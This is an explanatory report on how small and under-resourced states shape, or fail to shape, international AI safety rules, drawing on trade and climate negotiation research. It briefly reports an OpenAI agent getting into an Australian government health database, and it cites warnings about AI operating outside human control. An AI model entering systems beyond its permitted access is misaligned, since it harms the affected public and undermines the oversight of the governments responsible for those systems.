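# How low-capacity states shape, or fail to shape, international AI safety rules

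## The rules, the states and the forums

International AI safety rules are the treaties, declarations, technical standards, testing practices and reporting duties that governments and companies use to try to prevent serious harm from AI systems. The newest rules concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models, but the models affect other countries too. On 23 September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an agent made by OpenAI had got into a government database of health statistics. The UN Security Council held its first session on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI the same day, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an account of that week by New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

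Australia has officials who can investigate such an intrusion and take it up with the company, but many governments do not. A low-capacity state has too few specialist officials, too little money or too little technical expertise to follow a negotiation in full. It may still have a seat and a vote. Its participation is thin when it is formally present in a process but lacks the people, information or time to affect the result. Rules that others wrote will still apply to it, or change what AI products its citizens can buy and how safe those products are.

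### What counts as a rule

The form of a rule largely settles who gets a say in it.

A treaty binds only the states that ratify it. States usually sign first, which signals intent. Ratification, often after a vote in parliament, creates the legal duty, and the treaty enters into force only when enough states have ratified it. A declaration is a statement of shared intentions that leaders sign and no court enforces. But declarations often build on earlier ones. The Paris declaration of November 2026 cites five earlier efforts as its groundwork, two of them from the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. A state that had no part in drafting the earlier texts may find their wording already treated as settled.

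A technical standard is a document that explains how to do something, such as classify a risk or keep records on a model. Companies follow standards voluntarily until a law, a regulator or a large customer requires them to. Testing practice is even less formal. It consists of evaluators' habits in choosing which dangerous abilities to look for, how to test for them and how to report the results. Many evaluators work in AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks (some now use other names). The signers of the Paris text agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold benchmarks, stress-test results and protocols for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weak points). Whoever designs the standard format has considerable influence over which failures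 evaluators record.

The law of a large market can also shape rules elsewhere, and the EU's AI Act is the usual example. Companies that want European customers must meet European requirements, and other governments often borrow the text for their own laws. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe this "Brussels Effect" and the criticism that the borrowed rules may suit neither the economy nor the enforcement capacity of the country that borrows them. The likely result is paper compliance, in which a state adopts a rule in its laws or reports without applying it. A smaller country can write a law with the same reach. A Chilean bill, for example, would cover every AI system operating in Chile, wherever the deployer is. But Chile lacks a market large enough that a foreign company would redesign a product to keep it.

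A treaty therefore gives a weak state more protection, at least on paper, because the state can decline to ratify it. A laboratory and two institutes can agree on a testing method, or another country's parliament can pass a law, without asking for the weak state's consent. Most AI governance takes a lighter legal form than a treaty. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI found more than 40 types of AI governance instrument around the world, most of them voluntary and many at company level.

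### What makes a state low-capacity

Small size, poverty and lack of expertise are different problems, though people often conflate them. Liechtenstein, Andorra and San Marino are rich, and each has fewer than 100,000 inhabitants. They can pay for lawyers and consultants, but they are likely to lack an AI specialist in the civil service whom a ministry can spare for two weeks of talks. In an administration that small, whoever covers AI probably also handles telecoms and data protection.

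Nigeria has the opposite profile. It is poor per head, but it has over 200 million people and has sent hundreds of delegates to a single climate summit. A large delegation does not guarantee that any of its members can judge a technical proposal. Nigeria's House of Representatives gave a second reading to four consolidated AI bills in December 2024. Okolo and Raji examined one of them closely and found that it lacked the legal requirements and technical specifications the subject needs.

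A small state is not necessarily a low-capacity one. Singapore has published two editions of a general framework for governing AI and a separate framework for generative AI. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the China-led World Internet Conference, lists them beside the American and Chinese frameworks.

Expertise is the hardest shortage to fix because experts can leave. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI researchers move abroad. They also found that in mid-2025 no Pacific island country had a stand-alone framework for AI governance, though Fiji planned one by 2027. Several of these countries are small, poor and short of AI specialists. Their capacity still varies by subject. A Pacific ministry with experts in tuna licensing may have nobody who can interpret a model evaluation.

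The differences affect which kinds of help are useful. Technical assistance is the money, training, advisers, studies or equipment that outsiders give a state so that it can negotiate or carry out rules. Paying for travel helps a government that has an expert but no travel budget, but does little for one that has no expert. The UN's official list of the poorest and most structurally weak states, the least developed countries (LDCs), does not match the low-capacity group. Sierra Leone is on the list, but San Marino, which has a tiny civil service, is far from qualifying.

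### Where the rules come from

Some forums are universal, meaning any state may take part. Others are clubs, whose members were invited or selected. The table lists the main forums as of early December 2026.

| Forum | Who may take part | How it decides | What it produces | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | All 193 member states | One vote each; often by consensus | Resolutions on AI | No |
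| UN Security Council | 15 members, five of them permanent; others may speak by invitation | Nine votes in favour and no veto | A ministerial briefing on frontier AI in September 2026 | Its decisions can; a briefing does not |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All states, with companies, academics and civil society | Discussion; two co-chairs write it up | A co-chairs' summary | No |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Experts serving in a personal capacity | Agreement among the experts | Assessments and briefs | No |
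| UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture | 194 member states | The member states' conference adopts texts | *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) | No |
| AI summits (Britain, South Korea, France, India) | Governments and companies that the host invites | Each government decides whether to sign | Declarations and company pledges | No |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Selected governments' testing bodies | Agreement among members | Joint tests and shared methods | No |
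| Standards bodies (ISO, IEC, ITU) | National standards bodies in ISO and IEC; governments and companies in the ITU | Experts draft; members approve | Technical standards | Only where a law or contract demands them |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | The Council's 46 members, the EU and the 11 other states that negotiated it; further states by invitation once it is in force | A committee negotiated the text; each state ratifies for itself | A treaty | Yes for those that ratify, but it is not yet in force |
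| Paris Call (November 2026) | Governments, companies and civil society groups willing to endorse it | Each signs for itself | A declaration | No |
| "Manchester Compact" (planned for 2027) | Members of the G20: 19 states, the EU and the African Union | Consensus | A planned international agreement | Unsettled |

The last column of the table shows that the forums open to every state produce non-binding texts. The Security Council is the only UN organ in the table that can impose duties on all states, and the United States and China, home to most frontier developers, each hold a veto there. At the September briefing, the White House science adviser warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

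A universal forum may still be worth a small delegation's time. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) explains that including everyone gives the UN process its legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on anything beyond the minimum every state will accept. Open membership also doesn't rule out agenda capture, in which a few states, companies or officials control which issues come up and whose draft is the starting point. China is meanwhile assembling another grouping, the World AI Cooperation Organization.

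### A treaty and two declarations

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 European states, separate from the EU. Its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is the first binding international treaty on AI. The drafting took two years and included 11 states from outside the organisation. Five were Latin American: Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay (MercoPress, 2024).

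Of those five, only Uruguay has signed, in September 2025, a year after the treaty opened for signature. The Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) listed 21 signatories in late October 2026. Fifteen are Council of Europe members, among them Andorra, Liechtenstein and San Marino. The others are the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. No state from Africa, the Caribbean or the Pacific islands has signed. None of them took part in the negotiations, and a non-European state that did not negotiate cannot join until the treaty is in force and the existing parties invite it.

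Only the EU has ratified the treaty, in May 2026. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members, as Eunews reported when the treaty opened. The EU is not a member, so at least four more parties must ratify, including at least three members.

Even then the treaty will leave much to each party's choice, above all on private companies. A party must address the risks that companies create, but it declares for itself how, which is a large gap because private companies build the technology. Norway has said it will apply the convention's principles directly to private actors. Ukraine has said it will take "other appropriate measures", and the EU will rely mainly on its AI Act. A government with few lawyers could find this freedom a relief or use it as an excuse to do little, and the treaty would be in force either way.

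The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security went much faster. President Macron hosted a meeting on 9 November 2026, with most participants on video, and the declaration came out the same day. Its signers committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, accountability for everyone in the AI industry according to their role, and sharing information about serious incidents. Developers promised to be able to shut down their models and to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments recognised a need for laws that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. That may be the most valuable sentence in the document for a country that imports all its AI, although it only recognises a need. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the declaration has no shared limits on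 risk and that CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that it lacks teeth. China, Google, Meta and the United States did not sign, although the US treasury secretary took part in the discussion.

The published versions differ in their endorsers and their wording. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, and states that it remains open to new endorsements. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, omitting the Japanese firm Sakana AI. In the Canadian version, the urgent priorities are transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the *Paris Call for AI safety and security*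 (2026), published by the French president's office, add "verification". Verification is the part of any safety agreement that costs the most to carry out, and a ministry with one official on the file could easily miss the addition.

Sierra Leone is the only least developed country on the list. Its signature might have resulted from months of preparation or from a single telephone call, and the list doesn't show which.

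Britain wants to take AI safety to the G20, the forum of large economies, which it will chair in 2027, according to *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026), published by the Lebanese news site Libnanews on the evening of the Paris meeting. Three weeks later, the UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, named the plan the Manchester Compact and listed four subjects: human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. No small island state belongs to the G20. South Africa is the only African country with its own seat, and the African Union represents the rest. It is unclear whether countries outside the G20 will help write the text.

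### The count of 2024, and since

The best-known figure on exclusion from AI governance comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI. The body checked which of the 193 UN member states belonged to each of seven prominent non-UN initiatives. Seven states belonged to all of them, 68 to some and 118 to none. Chesterman, who was the body's principal researcher, identifies the seven states as the members of the G7 in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026).

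That half of the result is less striking than it sounds, because one of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers and no country outside the G7 could have scored seven. The figure of 118 is more informative, but it has limits. The count left out UN instruments, so it missed UNESCO's 2021 recommendation, which came from an organisation with nearly every state as a member. It also measured only membership, so Peru scored for belonging to the group that drafted the Council of Europe convention, whatever its delegates achieved there.

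Access has since widened a great deal, so the figure of 118 does not describe 2026. The UN Global Dialogue, open to every state, held its first session in Geneva in July 2026 with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. In the General Assembly's annual debate that September, 128 of 194 speakers raised AI, up from five delegations four years earlier. Regional texts have multiplied too. Okolo and Raji report that 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed an Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence at a summit in Rwanda in April 2025.

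But most of the new access is to discussion. Twenty states have signed the treaty, and nine governments have signed the Paris Call. In the same month as the General Assembly debate, the United States and China reached a bilateral deal on AI incidents. A government that was in none of the seven initiatives in 2024 can now speak about frontier AI in New York, but it probably still has no part in designing the tests.

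### What trade and climate talks can teach

AI negotiations are too recent to provide much evidence about low-capacity states. Trade and climate negotiations provide decades of evidence, often involving the same foreign ministries and the same staff shortages. In both, states are formally equal and decide mostly by consensus, so a delegation of two has the same right to object as a delegation of two hundred. Weak states have also formed coalitions in both. The best known is the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), through which small island and low-lying coastal states negotiate on climate change. Enough time has passed to see which promises governments kept.

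The comparison fails in several places. A few firms, as well as states, hold power over AI. Chesterman argues that a small number of private companies make many of the decisions that count, such as what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. The governments that keep strong powers over those companies are mostly those of the countries where the companies are based or earn their money. Companies lobby hard in trade and climate talks but do not sign the treaties, whereas on the first Paris list they outnumbered the governments.

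AI rules also change faster, at least the informal ones. The Uruguay Round of trade talks ran from 1986 to 1994, which gave a slow ministry time to learn the subject. Chesterman notes that within two years of the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, the British and American safety institutes had new names and the summit series had replaced "safety" in its title with "action". A government that needs a year to settle its position may find that the topic has changed by then. He also contrasts AI, which moves quickly and on which experts disagree, with climate change, where action is slow despite fairly clear agreement about the problem. A small island's climate negotiator can quote the UN climate panel's figures and expect other delegates to accept them, but its AI negotiator has to rely on tests that companies and a few institutes run on models she may never have access to.

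The most serious difference is that a weak state has less to offer in talks on AI. In trade talks even a small economy can lower tariffs, and in climate talks a country can pledge emissions cuts or protect a forest. A state with no frontier developer and a small market has no comparable concession to make on AI, because a developer could lose all its customers there with little effect on its business. Some such states have minerals, cheap electricity or useful data, but no forum in the table treats these as things to exchange for safety rules.

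This contrast can be exaggerated. Small islands emit almost nothing, so they never had large emissions cuts to trade either. Their influence in the climate talks came from acting together, from a procedure that let them object and from their standing as the people most at risk. A coalition could try the same in the UN's AI forums, but it would have a harder time in a forum that had not invited it. Lessons from trade and climate about staffing, coalitions and procedure should therefore apply to AI better than lessons about exchanging concessions.

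## Working out what the country wants

A delegate who does not know what the government wants can achieve little in a negotiation, so the first task is to write a short national position. It sets out what the country wants, in order of importance, what it would accept instead, and what it would refuse. A minister or the cabinet has to approve it. Otherwise, the government may give up a demand after one phone call while its delegate is still holding out for it.

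Writing such a document costs far less than flights and embassies, yet many governments go into talks without one. The best evidence on why comes from trade.

### What trade negotiators said about their own governments

*Manoeuvring at the Margins* (Jones and Deere Birkbeck, 2011) summarises a study by an Oxford research programme and the Secretariat of the Commonwealth, an association made up mostly of former British territories. The study draws on the views of more than eighty negotiators from thirty small states. In mid-2008 the researchers emailed a survey to 374 people in 61 countries, and about 84 answered each question. Over a quarter of them worked for businesses or NGOs. The researchers also interviewed 38 ambassadors and negotiators, most of them in Brussels or Geneva, and wrote seven country case studies.

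The interviewers asked negotiators to outline their objectives. Of the 31 who answered, nine could connect specific short-term aims to a long-term plan for the economy. The other 22 lacked clearly defined priorities, though that description is slightly harsh for six of them, who had clear aims for a particular text, such as the rules on fisheries subsidies, but nothing beyond it. For a country with one trade official, knowing what it wants from the text under negotiation may be enough. The remaining 16 gave answers like "furthering development aspirations", which are too vague for a delegate to turn into an amendment.

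One reason is that hardly anyone at home asks for a position. Many businesses found trade rules too complicated to lobby on, and ministers had other worries. Of 74 survey respondents, 46 said that missions "sometimes", "rarely" or "almost never" got feedback on the reports they sent home. Interviewees were more positive, with 17 of 24 describing good relations with their capital. But most of the 17 worked in Brussels, where ministers were paying attention to a trade deal with the EU. Only one of the five interviewees in Geneva said the same.

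Feedback therefore seems to follow political interest, and the survey supports this. Respondents most often chose either staff or political leadership as the biggest factor in a small state's influence. They said their own country would benefit most if its government gave trade higher priority, and ranked this well above civil service reform. *Manoeuvring at the Margins* quotes one respondent who thought leadership mattered only for the money and conditions it provides. The two views are compatible, since officials are more likely to write a position if a minister is waiting to read it.

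These are the opinions of the minority who replied. They can't prove that clear priorities produce better results, because a government with a lot at stake may both write a position and negotiate harder. Still, the problem seems to have lasted. The Commonwealth's *Commonwealth helps small and least developed states prepare for WTO ministerial conference* (2026) describes a two-day workshop where officials worked on their positions shortly before the World Trade Organization's meeting that March. Two days is hardly enough time to do more than refine an existing position.

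### Mauritius

Jones and Deere Birkbeck describe how Mauritius, an Indian Ocean island with fewer than 1.5 million people, kept a team of ten experienced negotiators from government and business in place while ministers came and went. The country did not have an abundance of experts. A presentation on Mauritian trade policy, hosted by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, lists brain drain and a lack of research support from universities as problems.

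Mauritius had a way of deciding what it wanted. From 1970 its leading business associations met in a Joint Economic Council and settled a common view before they approached the government. They supplied technical evidence and paid for their own people to join trade missions. They also checked producers' claims before passing them on, because they would have to deal with the same officials the next year.

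The results could be very specific. When the EU cut its guaranteed sugar price by a third, it offered compensation to producers in African, Caribbean and Pacific countries. The Mauritian government thought its share was too small, so the prime minister lobbied the EU directly and got it raised from 15 to 18 per cent, according to *Manoeuvring at the Margins*. A specific demand like this is much easier to negotiate than a general aspiration for development.

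The method had drawbacks. The council admitted only the best-established industries, and trade unions and small firms had much less access, so the Mauritian position was clear partly because fewer people helped shape it. A strong lobby can also give a country a position that suits the lobby. In Ghana, officials told the researchers that export companies, mostly subsidiaries of European firms, had pushed their government into initialling a deal with the EU. A country with a good position may still fail to use the agreements it negotiates. The Mauritian business paper Bizweek reports that Mauritius signs trade agreements capably but often follows them up poorly.

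Sugar planters knew what a price cut would cost them and told the government without being asked. Officials can't rely on this with AI. In a country that imports all its AI, the companies that know the subject best are foreign suppliers, and the organisations most exposed to an accident may not realise that they are. An official therefore has to ask the central bank, the main mobile operator, the largest hospital and the electoral commission.

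### What a state without frontier developers may want

Those conversations are likely to turn up six interests.

| Interest | The problem behind it | A demand a delegate could make |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from misuse and accidents | Criminals use a foreign model to attack the national payment network | Developers test for such abilities before release |
| Models that work safely in its languages | A model refuses a dangerous request in English and answers it in a local language | Developers publish safety results for named languages |
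| Access to models and computing power | The university cannot afford either | Donors subsidise computing; developers release open models |
| Warning of incidents | An AI agent enters a ministry's database and the minister learns of it from the press | Notice within a fixed number of hours |
| Redress | A faulty foreign system harms patients and nobody local is liable | Victims can claim against the developer |
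| Freedom to regulate | An agreement forbids rules stricter than the common standard | A clause that protects national law |

Each demand is reasonable on its own, but several conflict. The *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) from the South Centre, an intergovernmental research body of developing countries, calls for promoting open-source AI. Anyone can download an open model and adapt it to a local language, and no foreign company can cut off access. For the same reason, no company can recall the model after someone finds a dangerous flaw, and a competent user can train away its safeguards. A government that wants both openness and protection from misuse has to say when one takes priority over the other. For example, it could support open release only until outside tests show that a model gives real help with cyberattacks.

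Making AI safe in local languages can conflict with keeping control of national data. The South Centre wants governments to treat the data used to train AI as a sovereign resource, but a developer can't make a model safe in a language without plenty of text and speech in that language. Requiring safety tests in local languages can also reduce access, because a company may skip a small market rather than pay for tests in a language with a million speakers.

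Redress poses a different problem, because a judgment against a foreign company is worth little unless a court where the company has assets will enforce it. Enforcement requires shared rules on liability, and every shared rule takes away some of a country's freedom to regulate. The South Centre's formula is "interoperability, not uniformity", meaning national rules that differ but work together. That formula doesn't settle which differences a foreign court would accept.

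A government can keep all six interests on its list, but it has to rank them before the talks. Otherwise, its delegate will end up ranking them alone while negotiating.

### What governments asked for in September 2026

The UN meetings of September 2026 showed how differently governments rank their concerns about AI. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects statements from the week. Finland and Norway opened the week with a safety-first appeal for testing before deployment, independent evaluation and common standards. Twenty-two leaders supported the appeal at its launch. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned the Security Council about AI that operates outside human control, a danger he said no country could contain alone (*UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, The News International, 2026).

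Barbados, the only small state of the four considered here, asked for a fair procedure. Prime Minister Mia Mottley argued that AI will affect every state and so needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". This principle is hard to reject in public, but it doesn't specify what the rules should contain, and a powerful government could claim to have met it by inviting comments on a finished draft. Involving every state is also likely to produce a weak text, as in any universal forum, though Mottley's supporters can answer that states have less reason to carry out rules they had no part in writing.

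Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, was more specific. He took calls to slow frontier development seriously and wanted humans to stay in control at every stage, but he told the Security Council that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He argued that if a few set the pace while restrictions hold others back, existing divides will widen and a safety agenda could become a strategy of exclusion (Geo News, *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion*, 2026). He wanted the decisions taken in UN forums open to all, though Pakistan is also a founding member of China's new AI cooperation organisation.

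Dar's argument covers two policies that a position paper should keep apart. A limit on training the most powerful models restricts the leading companies and could even help others catch up, while limits on who may buy chips or use existing models restrict everyone else. A government can support the training limit and oppose the limits on access. But enforcing a training limit may require controls on chips, in which case Dar's worry would apply to it too.

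Nigeria objected to the fearful tone of the debate. Vice President Kashim Shettima, delivering the president's statement, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He granted that people could use AI to wage war but pointed to what it could do for health, schools and farming. The economic case for this view is real but uncertain. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a World Bank claim that AI could bring a century's worth of development in a decade if countries fix gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. The IMF puts the gain for sub-Saharan Africa at about 4% over a decade, under the right conditions. These claims are very different, and a finance ministry should ask which one its government is relying on. A safety advocate would add that the benefits depend on systems people can trust, such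 as the diagnostic systems a hospital uses.

The Democratic Republic of Congo wanted a larger share of the industry. Its foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said developing countries cannot be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", nor simply receive standards they had little part in making. The prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, backed a fund for building capacity and linked AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt, which the country mines. But building an industry takes decades, and in the meantime most Congolese will be users who need safe products, warnings and somebody to complain to. A delegation that spent all its effort on gaining a larger share of the industry would neglect those needs.

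Other speakers disagreed with all four. President Milei of Argentina argued against regulating in advance, while President Erdoğan of Türkiye called for a UN convention. Developing countries have no single position that a delegate could adopt.

### Is frontier safety a rich country's concern?

A stronger version of Shettima's development-first view is that a government that can't provide reliable electricity should leave the dangers of frontier AI to the countries that build it. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, give evidence on whether African governments act as if they believe this. They read 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten governments and the African Union, along with AI strategies from thirteen countries and the Union, and graded each document by hand. They distinguished "proximate" safety (disinformation, bias, surveillance and cybercrime)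 from "structural" safety (concentrated power, weakened human oversight and advanced systems that pursue harmful goals).

All fourteen strategies got the top grade for emphasis on development. On safety, two were rated "high", five "medium-high", one "medium" and six "low". Nigeria's strategy was one of the two rated "high" and includes a formal framework for assessing risk, which seems at odds with its vice president's speech. Most of the safety content focused on proximate risks. None of the documents gave much attention to structural risks, even though these governments are among Africa's most engaged on AI.

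So governments do act as though frontier safety were someone else's responsibility, though they may be wrong to. Iluobe and Selvan give two replies to the idea that safety is a luxury good, which a country pursues once it has met basic needs. First, the harms have already begun, as when altered audio clips and bots stirred up ethnic tension around Kenya's 2022 elections. Second, technology companies help shape which issues governments treat as priorities, so the companies are partly responsible for the neglect of safety.

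The first reply is not enough to make their case, because election disinformation is a near-term risk that the strategies already cover. A minister could accept the whole argument and still ignore frontier models.

A better reason is that the damage from a frontier model depends on the victim's defences. A model good at finding software flaws is a bigger threat to a country with one payment network and a handful of security staff than to one with thousands of specialists. Australia has no frontier developer, but an OpenAI agent still got into its health statistics. Poor countries therefore have a strong interest in frontier safety, but most of them lack power over the source of the risk.

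The dispute is about where one official's time will make a difference. A small delegation probably won't affect how fast companies are allowed to train new models, and the development-first camp is right that time spent on that question would be better spent elsewhere. But the delegation may influence whether incident warnings reach non-members, or which languages the tests cover. These are also frontier safety questions, and richer governments have little reason to raise them.

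### A one-page position

Velmora, an invented coastal state, has two million people, a national language few foreigners speak, one mobile-money company that handles most payments, and one official for AI. Its page might read as follows.

> Velmora's cabinet approved this position on international AI safety rules and will review it in twelve months. We have three requests, each with a fallback. First, anyone who must report a serious AI incident under the agreement should also tell our computer emergency team within 72 hours if the incident affects systems in Velmora, whether or not we have signed. The fallback is notice through the regional emergency team within seven days. Second, developers that sell models to our public bodies should publish safety results in Velmoran. The fallback is that they give our university free access to test the models and permission to publish what it finds.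 Third, people and public bodies in Velmora should be able to bring claims against a developer in our courts, and the developer's home state should enforce the judgments. The fallback is binding arbitration for claims by public bodies. We will not accept any text that limits our right to switch off an AI system in our own public services. We take no position on limits to training or on open models, and delegates should not speak on either.

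Warning comes first because a failure of the payment network would stop most trade within a day, and because other governments can easily grant it. Redress comes last, although it may be more valuable, because foreign courts would have to change what they do. Each fallback still gives the country something, but "Developers are encouraged to share information" would not, so the delegate should refuse that wording and report home.

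Velmora can protect its red line by itself, by declining to sign. A red line on what happens inside a foreign laboratory would be a bluff, because Velmora could not enforce it. The page leaves out cheap computing power, which the university badly wants, because the cabinet decided to ask development banks for it instead. That omission will annoy someone at the university, which suggests that the government did choose between priorities.

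### Signs that nobody has decided

When a country has no position, it usually shows in how its delegates talk. One Geneva negotiator told the Oxford and Commonwealth researchers, "my interventions are based on my experience, not my government's position". An experienced delegate can do good work that way, but the country's policy then changes when someone else takes the post. Other signs are an unranked list of demands, a delegate who can't name an acceptable second choice, and instructions that arrive after the session has closed. When a country's speeches and strategies diverge, as Nigeria's do, its delegates have to choose which to follow.

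Repeating a bloc's text is more ambiguous. A small state may have argued for that text inside the bloc and sensibly let a neighbour present it, or its delegate may have first read it that morning. Asking which paragraph the delegate would give up first usually separates the two cases, although a refusal to answer proves little. *Manoeuvring at the Margins* reports that 13 of 35 trade negotiators gave only vague accounts of their tactics, and allows that some may have been keeping a strategy secret. Putting the question to two ministries separately is more informative, because officials guarding the same position will at least agree on what it is about.

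## Choosing which meetings to attend and staffing them

Once a government has a position, it has to send someone to the meetings where delegates write the text, and few small states have many people to send. In *Manoeuvring at the Margins* (2011), negotiators reported that, on average, four officials in their capital worked full-time on trade negotiations. The study also found that twenty small states were members or observers of the World Trade Organization but had no permanent mission in Geneva, where it meets, though some may have opened one since. Most governments have a trade ministry but hardly any have an AI ministry, so a team of three or four for AI, some of them on loan from other offices, is a generous assumption.

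The number of people a state needs at a negotiation depends largely on how many meetings run at the same time. The climate talks are an extreme case and have the best data.

### The 15-delegate threshold

Klöck, Baatz and Wendler (2025), in *Procedural justice and (in)equitable participation in climate negotiations*, asked how large a delegation must be for the talks to be fair. They started from the philosopher Luke Tomlinson's view that every state should have equal status and an equal opportunity to influence decisions. Equal influence for Malta and Brazil seemed too demanding a standard, so they required only a sufficient opportunity. In practice, this meant that each delegation should have enough people to send one to every relevant meeting, formal or informal, attend some side events, talk to journalists and campaigners, and get some rest.

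Klöck and colleagues drew on several sources to choose 15 as a sufficient delegation size, which they call a rough estimate at the low end. One researcher had counted at least 17 meetings running at once during the 2014 conference, excluding closed ones. In a survey of negotiators from the Alliance of Small Island States, 41% of respondents thought their country should send four or five people, and 34.5% said six to ten. A negotiator from a least developed country had put the minimum at ten. The campaign group UNfairplay had seen delegations of around 17 struggle to take part fully.

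The proposed delegation size of 15 is a judgement, and the same evidence could support ten or twenty. Dan Osborn, who reviewed an early version of the paper, pressed for an explanation of whether the number came from data or from judgement. Three-quarters of the islanders surveyed would have been content with ten or fewer, perhaps because they could not imagine getting more. The safest reading is that 15 is roughly the size at which a delegation no longer has to skip important meetings. The figure does not show whether larger delegations win more.

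The researchers then compared the threshold with the official participant lists for the eight climate conferences from 2015 to 2023. The average delegation had grown from six or seven people in the late 1990s to 61. Even so, 31 parties averaged fewer than 15, and 105 parties, more than half, sent 15 or fewer at least once. About 70 countries were at or below the threshold at each conference from 2016 to 2019, but only 16 were in Dubai in 2023.

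Poverty only partly explains the differences in delegation size. The rank correlation between a country's average delegation and its income was 0.38, and with its population 0.52, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two rankings match. San Marino sent three people on average and Liechtenstein five, but both are rich, so travel money wouldn't enlarge their delegations. The Democratic Republic of Congo, one of the world's poorest countries, sent 298, and Tuvalu, which has about 11,000 inhabitants, averaged 26.

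### What a head count leaves out

A long list of delegates may contain few negotiators. The rest may be ministers' aides, security staff, campaigners or company representatives. Klöck and Castro (2022), in *Compensating for small delegation size in environmental negotiations*, cite a count of 398 delegates for Guinea at the 2015 Paris conference, though the lists behind the 15-delegate study give only 99. Guinea sent two people to the next interim session in Bonn, where the talks are more technical. Kilian de Ridder, the paper's other reviewer, asked what fraction of delegates negotiate, and Klöck and colleagues have no figure.

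Averages also hide large swings. Barbados averaged 18 delegates, comfortably above the threshold, but it sent ten or fewer to each of the first five conferences in the period, with a low of two in 2016, and then 68 to Dubai. Rwanda went from 11 people in 2017 to 191 in 2023, most of whom can't have had much practice.

Mauritius, whose stable trade team was covered in the discussion of national positions, shows the opposite pattern. It averaged nine delegates at the conferences from 2015 to 2023, well short of 15. But from 1995 to 2019, the period Klöck and Castro studied, it attended all 26 climate conferences and all 28 interim sessions, sending an average of one person to the interim sessions. Attendance doesn't measure what that person achieved, but other delegates would at least have known whom to ask.

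A small delegation can also mean that the government isn't interested. Klöck and colleagues assume that some countries would send more people if they could, but they admit their data can't show which ones.

### How small teams compensate

Klöck and Castro examined three ways a small delegation might make up for its size: bringing in outside experts, sending experienced negotiators and sending the same people each time. They used the participant lists of 54 meetings to study 112 countries with populations of 11 million or less. They measured experience as the average number of earlier meetings attended by the most experienced quarter of a delegation, and continuity as the share of delegates who had been at the previous meeting.

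Least developed countries and small islands relied most on outside experts, especially when they had around ten government delegates. Some one-person delegations consisted entirely of an outside expert, so it is unclear whose position that person was defending. Small developed countries used far fewer outside experts, who made up on average no more than a tenth of the delegation. The most experienced negotiators, who had attended almost every meeting since the start, came from delegations of only a handful of people. Continuity at the main conferences was also highest in the smallest delegations from developing countries.

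Some of this apparent compensation is arithmetic. The most experienced quarter of a four-person delegation is one person. In a delegation of forty it is ten people, and the tenth will usually have attended fewer meetings than the first. Similarly, if a delegation grows from five people to twenty, at most a quarter of the new one can have been in the old one. Klöck and Castro describe the data as extremely noisy, and they didn't control for wealth or distance to the meeting. They also had to leave out the countries that didn't attend, on average 27 of the 112 at each interim session and 13 at each conference.

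The case that small states deliberately choose which meetings to attend and whom to send rests more on individual examples. Tuvalu and the Marshall Islands spent heavily to get the same team to every session. Trade negotiators also valued continuity. *Manoeuvring at the Margins* quotes one who said that training courses matter less than "living through day-to-day interaction with your negotiating partner".

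A team of three can lose much of its experience when one person leaves. Many small states struggled to keep their best trade negotiators after a posting to Geneva or Brussels, because pay was low, promotion was unlikely and ministries reshuffled staff often. A government that depends on one veteran should send a junior colleague along to some meetings, even if that leaves a seat empty elsewhere.

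### Tickets, visas and hotel rooms

The UN climate secretariat runs a trust fund that pays for two delegates from each eligible developing country, and three from each least developed country and small island state. Klöck and colleagues calculate that the fund would have to quadruple its support to bring countries in the last two groups up to 12 delegates each, which is still short of their threshold, and they consider such an increase very unlikely. By 30 June 2026, the fund had received $1,886,442 in contributions for the year, from Australia, Austria and Germany (UNFCCC 2026). If it pays for two delegates from each of the 144 countries it covered in 2025, that comes to about $6,550 per delegate for the whole year, though more donors may have contributed since June.

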